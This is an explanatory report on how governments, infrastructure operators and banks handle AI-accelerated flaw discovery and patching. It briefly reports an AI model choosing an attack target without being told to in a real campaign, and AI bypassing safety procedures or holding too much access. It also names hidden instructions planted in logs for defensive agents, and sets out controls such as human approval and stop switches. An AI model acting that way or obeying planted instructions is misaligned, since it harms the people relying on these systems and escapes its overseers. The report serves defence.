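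AI developers, open-source organisations and operators of critical infrastructure may take part in Gold Eagle voluntarily. They share information about flaws and repairs, while reports of actual attacks still go through other channels. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) notes that the administration did not name the open-source and infrastructure participants at the launch, and that Gold Eagle coordinates repairs but does not order companies to make them.

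A company might hesitate to join if its report could be used against it in court, or if sharing information with a competitor could break competition law. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Wiley Rein, explains that the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 offers some protection by limiting liability for sharing information about threats and defensive measures, allowing companies to cooperate on cybersecurity without breaking competition law, and protecting confidentiality. But the Act was due to expire on 30 September 2026, and the White House official said that without renewal Gold Eagle would be "fundamentally challenged". A company considering whether to join should check whether the Act is still in force and, if necessary, ask for similar protections in a contract.

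Secrecy is the other concern, as it is for the EU's reporting platform. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, warned that attackers could break into one database instead of more than a thousand projects and companies. At the launch, Gold Eagle's administrators were still building a way to share details of flaws without leaks. They could tell most participants only which product to protect and how.

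There is little public evidence of what Gold Eagle has achieved. The White House said in July that it was already taking in and ranking flaws, but a month later experts told Cybersecurity Dive they were doubtful. Moussouris pointed out that Gold Eagle can prevent duplicate searches only among those who take part, and that CERT/CC lacks the money for enough analysts, so reports could wait for weeks or months. Alex Stamos of the AI security company Corridor said the private sector was already doing the job well and that the government should rebuild CISA, which had lost staff and partnerships. Moussouris and Stamos both work for companies in the field, but that doesn't make the shortage of analysts less of a problem.

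Private groups now offer similar services. IBM and Red Hat run Lightwell, the software security company Chainguard runs Athena, and the Linux Foundation has Akrites. A researcher who finds a flaw in a common package might not know which to contact first. Dan Lorenc, Chainguard's chief executive, expects most people to keep reporting flaws directly to the software's makers and to use Gold Eagle for those that need national coordination.

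That seems the right role for it. Unlike a volunteer maintainer, the government may know which flaws foreign spies are looking for and which industries criminals are targeting, and it can warn thousands of operators at once. Checking reports is less valuable than it was in spring because finders have become better at telling real flaws from false ones. Most importantly, coordination cannot replace engineers. Even if Gold Eagle removed all 200 duplicates a month in the original backlog example, the maintainers would still fall 500 repairs further behind every month.

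Moussouris also wants the Treasury to record a baseline now, so that outsiders can later judge whether the clearing house helped. The useful figures would be how long each flaw report takes to reach the software's maker, how long the repair takes, and what share of affected machines has the patch after 30 days. The number of reports would be less useful because it would measure only Gold Eagle's workload.

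### Britain and the European Union

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has advised organisations to prepare for a "patch wave", in which software makers release far more security updates than usual within a short period. While a clearing house tries to organise this surge centrally, the British advice leaves each organisation to cope with it by knowing what software it runs, turning on automatic updates where they are safe, and arranging in advance who may stop a machine at short notice. These preparations are useful even if no clearing house ever works well, but organisations still depend on software makers to write the patches.

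The EU relies instead on the Cyber Resilience Act's requirement that manufacturers report exploited flaws. This requirement covers far fewer flaws than Gold Eagle is meant to handle, and it does not determine who fixes which flaws first. But because reporting is compulsory, officials can learn of attacks from manufacturers that would not otherwise report them.

The US arrangement formally covers the most steps but has the least power over private companies. The best approach would probably combine compulsory reports of exploited flaws, a voluntary service that helps makers repair the rest, and practical advice for operators. Operators outside the United States also benefit from American repairs to shared software, though they may hear about the danger later.

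### The danger of faulty updates

Faster patching also leaves less time to notice mistakes. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out an update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines cancelled flights, and hospitals and banks lost access to important systems. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many crashed computers could not start properly to receive a correction, so staff had to repair them by hand.

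The update contained new rules for detecting attacks, not a patch for a flaw, but any update that reaches millions of machines at once and runs deep inside the operating system carries a similar risk. It did more damage than most cyberattacks, even though no attacker was involved. The technology outages of November 2026, in which experts suspected emergency patches as a cause, suggest that the danger remains.

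The usual remedy is a staged release. A company with 10,000 machines could install a patch on 100 of them, wait a few hours, then install it on 2,000 and finally on the rest. If the patch crashes computers, it crashes 100 instead of 10,000. CrowdStrike's faulty update crashed machines almost immediately, so even an hour's pause after a small first group would have prevented most of the damage. This schedule would miss a fault that appears only at the end of the month, when a bank runs its accounts.

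How long to test a patch depends on the machine. Suppose an untested patch has a 1% chance of causing an outage, and one day of testing would reveal the fault. If the bank's upload page has a 5% chance of being attacked successfully on any given day, the extra day is worthwhile only if an outage would be more than five times as harmful as a break-in. For an internal machine with a 0.1% daily chance, the outage need only be more than a tenth as harmful. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones precisely, but the example shows why a single deadline for every machine makes little sense.

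The bank should therefore patch its upload page within hours, after a short test on a spare server, and keep a copy of the old version in case the new one fails. If it can switch off uploads for a day, it can test for longer without leaving the page exposed. A bad update to the waterworks' control screen could interrupt the water supply, so the engineers there should test the patch fully and shield the screen from the rest of the network until they install it.

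## What infrastructure operators can do

Operators of power grids, water supplies, telephone networks, railways and hospitals often have to protect machines for years without a patch. They depend on operational technology, the computers that control physical processes. A common type is the programmable logic controller, a small, rugged computer that reads sensors and runs pumps, valves or motors.

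In late July 2026, attackers interfered with controllers at waterworks across the United States. In Braham, Minnesota, a town of about 1,700 people, the treatment plant's pump stopped. NPR's *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front* (2026) reports that the town drew on a storage tank and that workers restored the flow in a couple of hours by running the pump by hand. Attackers targeted more than 100 internet-exposed water systems that month, according to TechRadar's *CISA says over 100 US water systems were targeted in July 2026*. They changed passwords to lock operators out and changed network addresses to disconnect the controllers.

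Officials suspect Iran of the July attacks, though CISA has not named a culprit, and there is no public evidence that the attackers used AI. But on 19 August, five US agencies warned that unnamed attackers were using AI against Siemens controllers at infrastructure sites. SC Media's *Unspecified actors making AI-assisted attacks on critical infrastructure* reports that these attackers used AI to write scripts and disguise them as ordinary monitoring tools.

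### Why patches come late or not at all

A controller may run for 20 or 30 years, compared with perhaps five for an office computer. Patching a controller usually means stopping the process it controls. A power company may be able to do that only during a planned outage, and a hospital cannot switch off a ventilator that a patient needs. Telecommunications companies can often patch one set of equipment while a second set carries the calls, but a mistake in the core of the network can cut off access to emergency numbers.

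Suppliers add another delay, because they have to check that their products still work safely with the patch. A railway may need a new safety approval before it changes its signalling software. A hospital that patches a scanner without the manufacturer's consent may lose support for it. If the manufacturer no longer exists, there may be nobody to write or certify a patch. The operator then has to keep the old machine or buy a new one, and a new machine can require rewriting and retesting the program that runs the plant.

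A patch may also make no difference. Many older controllers accept commands from any computer that can reach them, because their designers assumed that only trusted machines would be on the same network. An attacker who can reach one of these controllers can operate it without exploiting a software flaw.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) thinks attackers will probably use AI by 2028 to exploit known flaws in old infrastructure technology on a large scale, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*.

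### What works without a patch

| Measure | What it stops | What it does not stop |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory of devices and connections | Nothing directly, but it reveals what needs protection | Any attack |
| Removal from the internet | Strangers who scan for exposed controllers | Intruders who come through the office or a supplier |
| Separate office and control networks | Most intrusions that begin with an email or an office password | Attacks through connections the operator still allows |
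| One-way link | Commands sent from outside over that link | Infected laptops and memory sticks |
| Strong authentication | Guessed or stolen passwords | Flaws that bypass the login, or a hijacked session |
| Monitoring | Long, unnoticed intrusions, if someone responds | Attacks that finish before anyone responds |
| Offline backups | Permanent loss of programs and settings | Theft of data, or the first hours of an outage |
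| Manual operation | A long loss of service | The intrusion itself |

An inventory has to include connections that staff don't know about. Many of the controllers attacked in July were connected to a cellular modem with no firewall in between (Paganini, 2026, *CISA Warns Water Utilities*). CISA warned that suppliers and contractors had installed some of these modems, and advised even well-protected utilities to check for them.

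A one-way link is hardware that carries data in only one direction, for example through an optical cable with a light source at one end and only a sensor at the other. If a water utility uses one to send data from a pumping station to its office, managers can see the water level, but nobody in the office can send a command to the pump. The supplier can't use the link for remote repairs either, so the utility may have to pay for more site visits.

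Monitoring helps only if someone is available to act on it. Elastic, which sells security software, found that attackers used stolen credentials an average of eight minutes after the first infection, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies*. A grid company with a night shift might respond in time, but a town with one operator probably won't.

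Manual operation works best at a small waterworks. A hospital can switch to paper records, but it will treat fewer patients. A railway can stop its trains safely, though passengers then have no service. Nobody can route millions of phone calls by hand, so a telecommunications company needs spare equipment that an intruder in the main system can't reach.

### One small utility's choices

Suppose the waterworks with the vulnerable control screen serves 1,700 people, as Braham's does, and has one operator, an office computer and almost no security budget. The operator first walks around the plant and lists every device, cable and antenna. This takes a day, and the operator finds a modem that the supplier installed years ago for remote repairs.

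Unplugging the modem costs nothing and blocks the route that attackers used in July, but the supplier then has to drive out for every repair. During the attacks, the city of Plymouth, Minnesota, disconnected cellular equipment at two water towers and several sewage pumping stations, and crews continued the work by hand, according to Tenable's *Coordinated "cyberattack" on U.S. water utilities*.

On the same day, the operator changes the default passwords and copies the controller's program and settings to a drive that is then kept unplugged. If an attacker later locks the controller, the operator may be able to reset it and reload the program instead of waiting for the supplier to rebuild it.

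Next, the operator practises running the pump by hand. If each resident uses 300 litres, the town needs 510,000 litres a day. A half-full tank holds 250,000 litres, which would last about 12 hours, or nearly 24 if residents halved their use. That is plenty of time for an operator who can restart the pump in two hours, but the town may run out of water if the operator has never tried and the supplier can't come until Wednesday.

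The first major expense is a firewall between the office and the control network. If the utility depends on remote repairs, it also needs a secure gateway where the supplier logs in with a hardware key. Strangers can reach this gateway, so the operator must patch it within days. After that, the utility could join a shared monitoring service. A one-way link can wait, because the operator can read the water level at the plant.

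These protections make the picture-file flaw much less urgent. No outsider can reach the control screen directly, and the operator can avoid opening picture files on it until the supplier's next annual visit. Replacing the screen would cost more than unplugging the modem did and would probably reduce the danger less.

### What operators must do and what agencies advise

In the EU, operators' main duties come from NIS2, a directive on the security of essential services in sectors such as energy, transport, health, water and digital infrastructure. Operators must manage their cyber risks, including those from suppliers. They must also keep backups and send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident. For the most important operators, national law must set the maximum fine at €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or above that level.

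NIS2 was written before these AI models existed, but its duties apply whether or not an attacker uses AI. Because it is a directive, each EU country had to pass its own law to implement it by October 2024. In July 2026, the European Commission took four countries to the EU's Court of Justice for failing to do so, according to Osborne Clarke's *UK Regulatory Outlook July 2026* (2026). The Commission also presented an action plan on cybersecurity and AI that month, but it does not itself bind operators.

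NIS2 generally exempts organisations with fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in turnover, so a waterworks as small as Braham's would probably have no duties under it. In the United States, federal law similarly requires water systems to assess their cyber risks only if they serve more than 3,300 people. Companies that run the high-voltage grid must meet stricter standards.

Most of what US agencies have asked of operators since April is voluntary. CISA's June patching directive sets deadlines for civilian federal agencies, while infrastructure operators are only "strongly encouraged" to follow it, according to AFCEA. On 30 November, CISA urged operators to reduce their exposure to the internet, improve detection and practise their response to an attack.

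CISA's most demanding advice is CI Fortify, a planning framework from May. CISA wants operators to prepare for a crisis in which they can't trust their internet connection or suppliers, and attackers are already inside the control network. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Urges Critical Infrastructure Providers to Make Plans to Remain Operational* reports that operators should be able to run cut off from other networks for weeks or months, and rehearse replacing damaged parts. Duncan Greatwood of the security company Xage objects that isolation alone doesn't stop an intruder who is already inside. Operators therefore also need barriers within the control network.

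CI Fortify is voluntary, but in *CISA's CI Fortify Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring expects it to matter in lawsuits and insurance disputes after an attack. A large operator that ignored the initiative might have to explain why in court or to its insurer.

US agencies published a warning about attacks on controllers in April and updated it on 22 July, according to IC3 (2026), the FBI's centre for reporting internet crime. The warning was not enough to prevent the outages in Minnesota, which began four days after the update, when many controllers were still on the internet. Some utilities may never have seen the warning, and others may not have known about their modems.

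### Britain's Cyber Shield

The NCSC has asked infrastructure operators to plan for severe cyber threats, according to Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook*. It also has a longer-term plan, Cyber Shield, which would use AI agents to defend critical services. The Record describes pairs of agents, a "red" one that searches for weaknesses and a "blue" one that defends against attacks as they happen. Each organisation would control the agents for its own systems.

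Agents in different organisations would also share information, so what one water company's agents learn from an attack could help another company block it. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense* reports that the NCSC wants agents that can find and deal with flaws by themselves. The NCSC will test the technology with government and critical industries before moving to commercial products, according to ITPro's *The NCSC wants to build an AI-powered 'Cyber Shield'*.

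GCHQ, the intelligence agency that includes the NCSC, said in May that it aimed to have Cyber Shield running within five years, as Digital Watch's *GCHQ outlines AI-driven cyber defence programme for protecting critical infrastructure* reports. That could be as late as 2031, three years after the NCSC expects attackers to be exploiting old infrastructure technology at scale, so British operators can't wait for it before taking the simpler measures.

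### Whether Executive Order 14409 has helped small operators

The executive order of 2 June gave CISA 30 days to issue directives and guidance that would expand AI-enabled defensive tools. It also told CISA to help operators such as rural hospitals and local utilities get security tools and services, including frontier models "where appropriate". The Federal Register text makes this subject to available funding and gives no operator a right to demand anything. The order also asks officials to look for grant money for applicants developing AI tools to find flaws, so a town that needs a firewall would not qualify.

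Federal agencies were the first to be promised access to an AI platform. CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, made the promise to CISA's federal partners in the week of the order, according to Federal News Network's *CISA close to issuing new cyber AI directive* (2026). Gold Eagle, the US clearing house, may help small operators indirectly by getting their suppliers to fix flaws.

Pilot projects led by the White House's National Cyber Director provide more direct help. Project Watershed 250 began in Texas on 31 August and offers water utilities free security assessments and hands-on help with repairs, according to Texas Cyber Command's *Texas to Lead Project Watershed 250 Cybersecurity Pilot* (2026). SC Media's *New water sector cybersecurity program launches in Texas* reports that the project will also test AI and security tools from companies including Microsoft and Dragos, a specialist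 in industrial security. A similar six-month project for rural hospitals started in South Carolina on 26 October, according to MeriTalk's *ONCD Launches 6-Month Rural Hospital Cyber Pilot in South Carolina*. It includes backup technology to keep hospitals running after an attack.

Texas has more than 10,000 water and wastewater systems, and the official announcement did not specify how many would take part, according to MeriTalk's *White House Launches Program to Secure Water Systems in Texas*. The pilot's length is also unclear, since SC Media reports six months while the National Cyber Director called it a 60-day pilot in September. Some small operators have been offered free help, but there is no public evidence that the order has given any of them a frontier model.

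In October, Accenture, Dragos and the SANS Institute, a training organisation, offered free equipment, software and training to up to 500 small utilities. *Tech trio launches $10 million initiative to help under-resourced utilities bolster cybersecurity* (Greig, 2026) reports that the programme is open to water, electricity and gas utilities with less than $100 million in annual revenue, about 97% of the total. The $10 million budget works out at $20,000 per utility, which could make a real difference to a small waterworks. But even if all 500 places went to water and wastewater systems, they would cover about 0.3% of the more than 150,000 in the country.

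### Is basic security enough?

The best evidence that basic security is enough comes from past attacks. In its November alert, CISA said it had dealt with many incidents involving AI attack tools, including ARTEX, the program found in the Korean bank attacks. It said these tools let attackers work faster and against more targets, but do not change their techniques or the vulnerabilities they look for. If so, existing defences still work against them.

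An attack on a water utility in Monterrey, part of the AI-assisted campaign against Mexican government agencies, supports the same conclusion. WaterWorld's *Cyberattackers used AI to map pathways into water utility OT systems* reports that Claude identified a gateway to the utility's control systems as a promising target without being told to. The attacker tried to get through it but failed. Dragos, which investigated, found no new techniques for attacking industrial systems and recommended separate networks, strong authentication and monitoring. Dragos sells such protection, but its advice also applies to the July attacks.

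One good objection is that past attackers mostly didn't have the best models. *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices* (Jones, 2026) describes tests in which Claude helped plan attacks on controllers that water utilities use. Such attacks used to require rare knowledge of industrial equipment. Mythos Preview has also completed AISI's simulated industrial attack, Cooling Tower. A second good objection is that if a model finds a zero-day in the secure gateway, an attacker may get past the device meant to protect the plant.

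The second is that many small utilities can't manage even the basics. John Watters of the security company iCounter told SC Media that a utility may have one IT person looking after everything from email to the controllers. Telling that person to divide the network and monitor it around the clock achieves little unless somebody helps do the work.

Basic security measures would probably have stopped most of the known attacks on water controllers, so small utilities should pay for them first. These measures are not enough for a national grid or a major hospital, which a hostile state might attack using newly discovered flaws. Those operators must also be able to keep working while an intruder is inside their systems.

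### Should operators run frontier models themselves?

Large operators can use a frontier model to search their own code for flaws, check thousands of firewall rules and sort alerts faster than their staff could. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, written with the NCSC, recommends using AI to strengthen systems and detect threats. Anthropic has given some power and water companies early access through Glasswing. OpenAI has promised Ukraine more than $1 billion in subsidised AI tools and resources to protect its infrastructure. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Ukraine partner on ‘Daybreak’ program to protect power grids*, reports that Ukraine plans to use them to automate some of its cyber defences. Ukraine has more reason than most countries to accept the risks because its power grid is under constant attack.

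The risks are much greater if an agent can act on a live control system. Suppose firefighters need extra water at three in the morning, and the operator logs in from home to start a second pump. An agent that mistakes the unusual login for an attack and blocks it could do more harm than an intruder. Even a harmless-looking scan can crash an old controller. An attacker might also hide instructions for the agent in a log it reads.

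The Australian Signals Directorate's *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, written with CISA, warns that an AI model of a plant may become less accurate over time and that AI may bypass safety procedures. According to CyberMaterial's *NCSC releases agentic AI security*, the Five Eyes agencies also warn that AI agents may have too much access and may act faster than people can check. This is also a problem for Cyber Shield, because a defender that waits for human approval may be too slow to stop an automated attack.

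Operators can reduce the danger by letting an AI agent act quickly where a mistake is easy to undo, such as blocking an office laptop, but requiring a person's approval for anything that affects a pump or a power line. The agent can study copies of the plant's settings, logs sent over a one-way link, or a spare controller on a workbench. Simple physical protections, such as a valve that opens when the pressure gets too high, should keep working whatever the software does.

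A utility with one operator has little reason to run a frontier model. The utility usually can't see its supplier's source code, and a list of 200 possible flaws would only add to the operator's work. The supplier should run the model and send out tested patches, because one patch can protect every waterworks that uses the same control screen.

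## What banks and their supervisors are doing

Banks can patch faster than waterworks can, because most of their machines are ordinary computers that can restart overnight. But a faulty patch at a large bank can hold up wages and card payments for millions of people. Banks answer to supervisors, officials who monitor individual firms all year and already have wide powers over how those firms run their technology. Since April, supervisors have used those powers to press banks to patch faster and prepare for break-ins, with almost no new rules.

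### How a supervisor can act without a new law

The mildest step a supervisor can take is to publish expectations, in which it explains how it interprets existing law. Expectations are not binding in themselves, but an inspector who later finds a weakness can compare the bank's conduct with them and cite the underlying law. The Bank of England, the Treasury and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how British financial firms behave, say in a footnote to their May statement that it is not intended to introduce new expectations. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) still advises firms to read the statement alongside the FCA's existing requirements on governance and controls, which are binding.

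A supervisor can also write to banks and ask for a reply by a set date, or put the same questions to a group of firms and publish what it learns. An inspection goes further, because the bank has to open its records and systems. Germany's supervisor, BaFin, has created a division for "IT spotlight" inspections, which take far less time than a full review, according to Crisanto and colleagues.

Supervisors' most forceful step is to impose a requirement on a single bank. The European Central Bank (ECB), which directly supervises the largest banks in the euro area, can order a bank to improve its controls or hold more capital, and take enforcement action if it doesn't. It can also give a bank non-binding guidance. This year it set binding limits on borrowing for 14 banks and gave guidance on the subject to five, according to Reuters' *EZB* (2026).

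Senior managers of British banks can face personal penalties if they fail to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach of the rules in their area. The law firm A&O Shearman, in *Proposed Financial Services Cyber And AI Guidance* (2026), expects the latest British proposals to shape how supervisors judge those steps, even though the guidance would not be binding. A manager who had ignored the guidance before a break-in would find it hard to defend that choice.

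### What supervisors have asked for

Crisanto, Currat and Yong wrote their September survey for the Financial Stability Institute, which supports financial supervisors around the world. The survey covers authorities in 11 jurisdictions and finds that they have mostly told banks to carry out existing practices faster. It is a good guide to what the authorities have said but does not measure whether banks have become safer.

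| Response | What it asks of firms | Date | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK joint statement, 15 May | Faster repairs, control of suppliers, readiness to recover | None | No, but existing rules are |
| ECB letter, 7 July | A written action plan | 31 October 2026 | The letter relies on binding EU rules |
| FCA review, 2 September | Answers to questions about their own bottlenecks | None | No |
| UK draft cyber guidance, 19 November | Clearer standards for existing duties | Comments by 26 February 2027 | No, but existing rules are |
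| UK practices on AI, 19 November | Preparation for AI-related cyber risks | None | No |

The British statement calls on firms to fix flaws "more quickly, more frequently, and at scale" while limiting the operational risks of doing so. It also calls on boards to understand the danger, pay to replace unsupported systems and consider whether their insurance is adequate.

The ECB was more demanding. Claudia Buch, who chairs its supervisory board, wrote to bank chief executives in *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats* (Buch, 2026). The letter went to 110 banks, according to Euronews (2026). Each had to submit a plan with specific measures, the staff and money to carry them out, named responsibilities and a timetable. The short-term priorities are faster patching, better monitoring and checks on suppliers, starting with systems exposed to the internet. Over the longer term, banks should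 replace old technology, divide their networks and practise recovering from attacks that get past their outer defences. To free up staff, the ECB postponed its annual IT questionnaire from September to February.

The deadline also applied to the euro-area subsidiaries of American banks such as JPMorgan and Citi, as Pape notes in *ECB tells banks*. Other central banks were less prescriptive. On the day of the letter, the Bank of England's governor, Andrew Bailey, said the Bank's approach was "not about issuing edicts", according to CNA's *ECB tells banks to bolster AI cyber defences*. Michelle Bowman, who leads supervision at the US Federal Reserve, called for a lighter touch on lower-risk uses of AI. She was mainly discussing how banks adopt AI, so her remark is not evidence that the Federal Reserve would tolerate slow patching.

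Hong Kong's central bank told banks in June to review their defences on the assumption that attacks would come at machine speed and scale. Crisanto and colleagues report that the central bank is also developing a new test of how well banks respond and recover. Australia's banking supervisor, APRA, wrote to the industry on 30 April. It later encouraged firms with early access to frontier models to share what they learned with firms that had no such access. In August, APRA and Australia's securities regulator published a checklist for boards and executives.

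### The duties behind the ECB's letter

The ECB's letter relies on the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), an EU regulation that has applied to banks and most other financial firms since January 2025. DORA makes a bank's board responsible for the bank's technology risks. The bank must keep an inventory of its systems, test its defences and ability to recover, and report major incidents. It must also record, test and approve changes to its systems. Detailed rules under DORA require each bank to set its own deadlines for installing patches and to have an emergency procedure for urgent ones.

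A bank cannot pass these duties to a supplier. The law firm Linklaters notes that DORA requires certain terms in banks' contracts with technology suppliers. In the letter, Buch adds that these contracts should reflect the need for rapid repairs. If a supplier has promised only to install patches monthly, the bank may have no right to demand one sooner.

The letter mostly asks banks to show how they will do what the law already requires. InfoCom, a Greek technology publication, reported that the ECB did not intend to penalize banks over the plans themselves but could use them to compare banks and intervene where it found gaps. The ECB could therefore use its existing powers to issue a binding order later to a bank with a poor plan.

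### Forty critical flaws in one morning

When software makers announce dozens of critical flaws at once, a bank has to decide how to respond. Regulation Tomorrow (2026) lists questions from the FCA's review that would help. Firms should consider how easily an attacker could use each flaw and whether they could combine it with others. They should also consider whether the affected system is exposed, what other protections it has and which services depend on it.

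The bank first compares the list with its inventory. By eleven o'clock, it has sorted the flaws into five groups:

| Where the flaw is | Number | What the bank does |
|---|---|---|
| Software it doesn't use | 14 | Nothing further |
| Systems exposed to the internet | 6 | Patches or switches them off the same day |
| Critical internal systems, such as payments | 5 | Shields them now and patches after full tests |
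| Other internal systems | 12 | Tests and patches them over the following days |
| Suppliers' services | 3 | Gets a repair date and limits the connection until then |

The bank's board has agreed in advance who can approve urgent patches and shut down services, because it cannot meet every time a patch comes out. The head of security can switch off a minor function without further approval. An emergency group from security, IT operations and the affected business approves urgent patches. Only the chief operating officer can stop a service that most customers need, such as online banking. The board gets a report on these decisions the same evening, including any decision to leave a serious flaw unpatched.

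The bank patches one flaw before running full tests because attackers are already exploiting it. The flaw is in the two gateways that employees use to log in from home. The bank cannot switch them off, because half its staff can only do their work remotely. It patches one gateway, checks that people can log in, and patches the other an hour later. It then searches both for signs of an intruder and runs the full tests that night.

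This is the only patch the bank installs before its usual tests. No outsider can reach the payment system directly, and it is processing wages that day, so engineers block every connection it doesn't need and test its patch until the weekend.

The picture flaw affects the page where customers upload documents. The bank closes the page for a day while it tests the patch, because delaying mortgage applications does less harm than letting someone steal the customer database. It runs a two-hour automated test on copies of four other internet-facing systems, then patches the systems that afternoon. One supplier cannot say when it will repair its service, so the bank cuts that supplier's connection to customer data and accepts slower credit checks.

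The bank's notice tells customers that document uploads will return on Wednesday, that payments and cards are working, and that they can bring urgent documents to a branch. It doesn't name the vulnerable software, because doing so could help an attacker. It also warns customers that the bank will never ask for their password, because criminals often use disruption as an excuse for fraudulent calls.

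If the bank discovers that an attacker got in, it must decide whether the incident is major under DORA. If it is, the bank must send its supervisor a first report within four hours of that decision and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of the incident. It must also tell customers without undue delay if the incident affects their financial interests. The announcement of 40 flaws does not by itself trigger these duties.

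The ranking may change during the day. According to Linklaters, the FCA's review found that frontier models can combine lower-rated flaws into a new route of attack. If one of the 12 ordinary internal flaws would let an intruder steal an administrator's password for the payment system, the bank should move that flaw to the front of the queue, but someone who knows the bank's network has to notice the connection first.

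The bank can handle one such day, but it could not keep up if this happened every week. It has to patch 23 of the flaws itself. If one team needs a day to fully test and install each patch, three teams need eight working days. With the same number of flaws every Tuesday, they would complete 15 patches a week and fall eight further behind, reaching a backlog of 80 after ten weeks.

### Limits on the bank's own AI agents

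AI agents could shorten the queue by sorting reports, running tests and looking for intruders, but the FCA's review is cautious about how much they help. Firms told the FCA that models without good tools and expert checks produced long lists of flaws that were technically possible but hard to confirm or act on. These are the firms' own accounts, but they fit the experience of open-source maintainers.

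The Bank of England published an article on the same day about the harnesses that turn a model into a working defence tool. Mondaq's *Frontier AI And Cyber Resilience* explains that a bank has to decide how much of its information to give the model. An agent that can see the whole network will find more routes of attack, but anyone who takes it over will learn the network's layout. The article recommends a design with replaceable parts, so that a bank can change models without rebuilding everything.

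For agents, Crisanto and colleagues identify controls that go beyond carrying out old rules faster. They say banks should keep an inventory of their agents and a log of what each one does. Banks should also limit the tools, data and outside systems an agent can reach, require a person's approval for high-impact actions, and have a reliable way to stop the agent. In the letter, Buch similarly calls for human oversight of AI tools and an assessment of their risks before banks use them.

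Requiring human approval can delay a bank's response to a fast-moving attack. Crisanto and colleagues cite CrowdStrike's finding that criminals in 2025 took 29 minutes on average to move from their first point of entry to another system. A manager called at home during the night might take longer than that to respond, so the bank needs someone on duty at night with the authority to decide.

The agent can block a laptop by itself, as at a power company, but a person should approve anything that stops payments. An agent that mistook the month-end payroll for an attack could leave thousands of people unpaid. People should also check the agent's written findings. A&O Shearman warns that errors in AI-generated accounts of an attack can end up in regulatory reports and affect what the bank says long afterwards.

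### Are faster versions of the old rules enough?

Most supervisors think the existing rules are broadly sufficient if banks carry them out faster. There is good evidence for this, since known attacks have mostly used familiar weaknesses, including the reused passwords and slow detection at the South Korean banks. A new law would not have stopped the password reuse, and it would have taken years to agree, by which time the models it described might be obsolete.

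To patch faster, the bank with three testing teams has to hire more people, automate its tests or accept more untested patches. The FCA found that the engineers who write repairs and the staff who approve changes were under considerable pressure. Buch has asked boards in a letter to check whether they have enough money, staff and capacity to make changes. Engineers who know a 30-year-old payment system are hard to find, so a bank may not be able to hire them by spring even with a larger budget.

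A deeper problem is that the rules demand both caution and speed. Change-control rules require tests and approvals because careless updates have often caused outages, while other rules require banks to fix dangerous flaws promptly. A bank may be in trouble with its supervisor if it patches quickly and crashes its payment system, or if it tests for a week and suffers a break-in. British firms must also set an impact tolerance, the longest disruption they could accept, for each important service. A&O Shearman notes that cutting off an attacker may push a service past that limit, with regulatory consequences.

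Supervisors reply that banks should balance the two risks. Buch wants change procedures that allow rapid, risk-based repairs "while maintaining operational stability". That is sensible, but it doesn't tell an engineer which to put first when speed and stability conflict. The Institute of International Finance, a global association of banks and other financial firms, wants greater tolerance for planned downtime, according to Crisanto and colleagues. Its members would benefit, but so would customers if banks took dangerous pages offline sooner as a result.

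Under British rules that take effect on 18 March 2027, firms won't have to report a routine, controlled outage unless it goes wrong and causes enough harm, according to Mondaq's *Operational Resilience*. Supervisors could add that they will not penalise a bank for a short shutdown to block an active attack if it followed a procedure it had agreed and rehearsed beforehand. They could still punish a bank that needed emergency shutdowns every month because it never replaced its old systems.

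The ECB's letter went only to the largest banks, but Mondaq's *ECB Requires Significant Institutions To Address AI-enabled Cybersecurity Threats* expects national supervisors to make similar demands of **smaller banks**. A bank with two security staff could hardly sort through 40 flaws by eleven o'clock, and it may not know which of its suppliers' products contain them.

Supervisors usually apply proportionality, which means asking less of small, simple firms. This is right for paperwork, since a small bank doesn't need a 60-page plan. Under the new British rules, smaller firms will generally send one short incident report instead of several updates. But criminals who scan the internet for an unpatched gateway attack small banks as quickly as large ones. A small bank needs the same protection within the same few days, so it probably has to buy most of it from a supplier. Supervisors would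 help it more by publishing plain contract terms for emergency patches than by shortening its questionnaire.

Buch's letter and the British statement also lack **measurable deadlines**. Buch tells each bank to set a timetable, but neither document gives patching times in days or hours. The closest British guidance comes to a number is voluntary advice from the Cross Market Operational Resilience Group, in which banks and authorities work together. Crisanto and colleagues report that the group expects repair times to shrink from weeks to days and sometimes hours. By comparison, CISA gives US federal agencies three days to fix the most urgent flaws.

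The FCA's chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, defended the British approach by saying that the response "shouldn't always be more rules", according to LBC's *Financial regulators clarify cyber resilience expectations as threats grow*. The November proposals also avoid prescribing particular technologies. The supervisors' position is reasonable, because a three-day limit would be too slow for the bank's login gateway and dangerously fast for its payment system.

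Supervisors could collect comparable figures without setting one deadline for everything. Every bank could report how many hours its internet-facing systems stayed exposed after a critical flaw became public, counting a system as safe once the bank had patched it, shielded it or switched it off. It could also report how many emergency patches caused an outage. A supervisor would need both figures, since a bank could improve either one by neglecting the other. DORA already requires the banks it covers to set their own patching deadlines, so asking how often they miss those deadlines would be a small addition.

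### What the November guidance adds

The British regulators published their draft guidance after firms reported 38 cyber incidents to the FCA in October, the second-highest monthly total in five years. The Paypers' *FCA, BoE, and PRA issue cyber resilience guidance* reports that the regulators want firms to be able to rebuild critical systems from scratch, without relying on backups that an attacker may have damaged. (The PRA, or Prudential Regulation Authority, is the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers.) This requirement is much more specific than the May statement's request to recover quickly. A bank can test whether it meets the requirement by giving engineers empty machines and timing how long they take to make the first payment.

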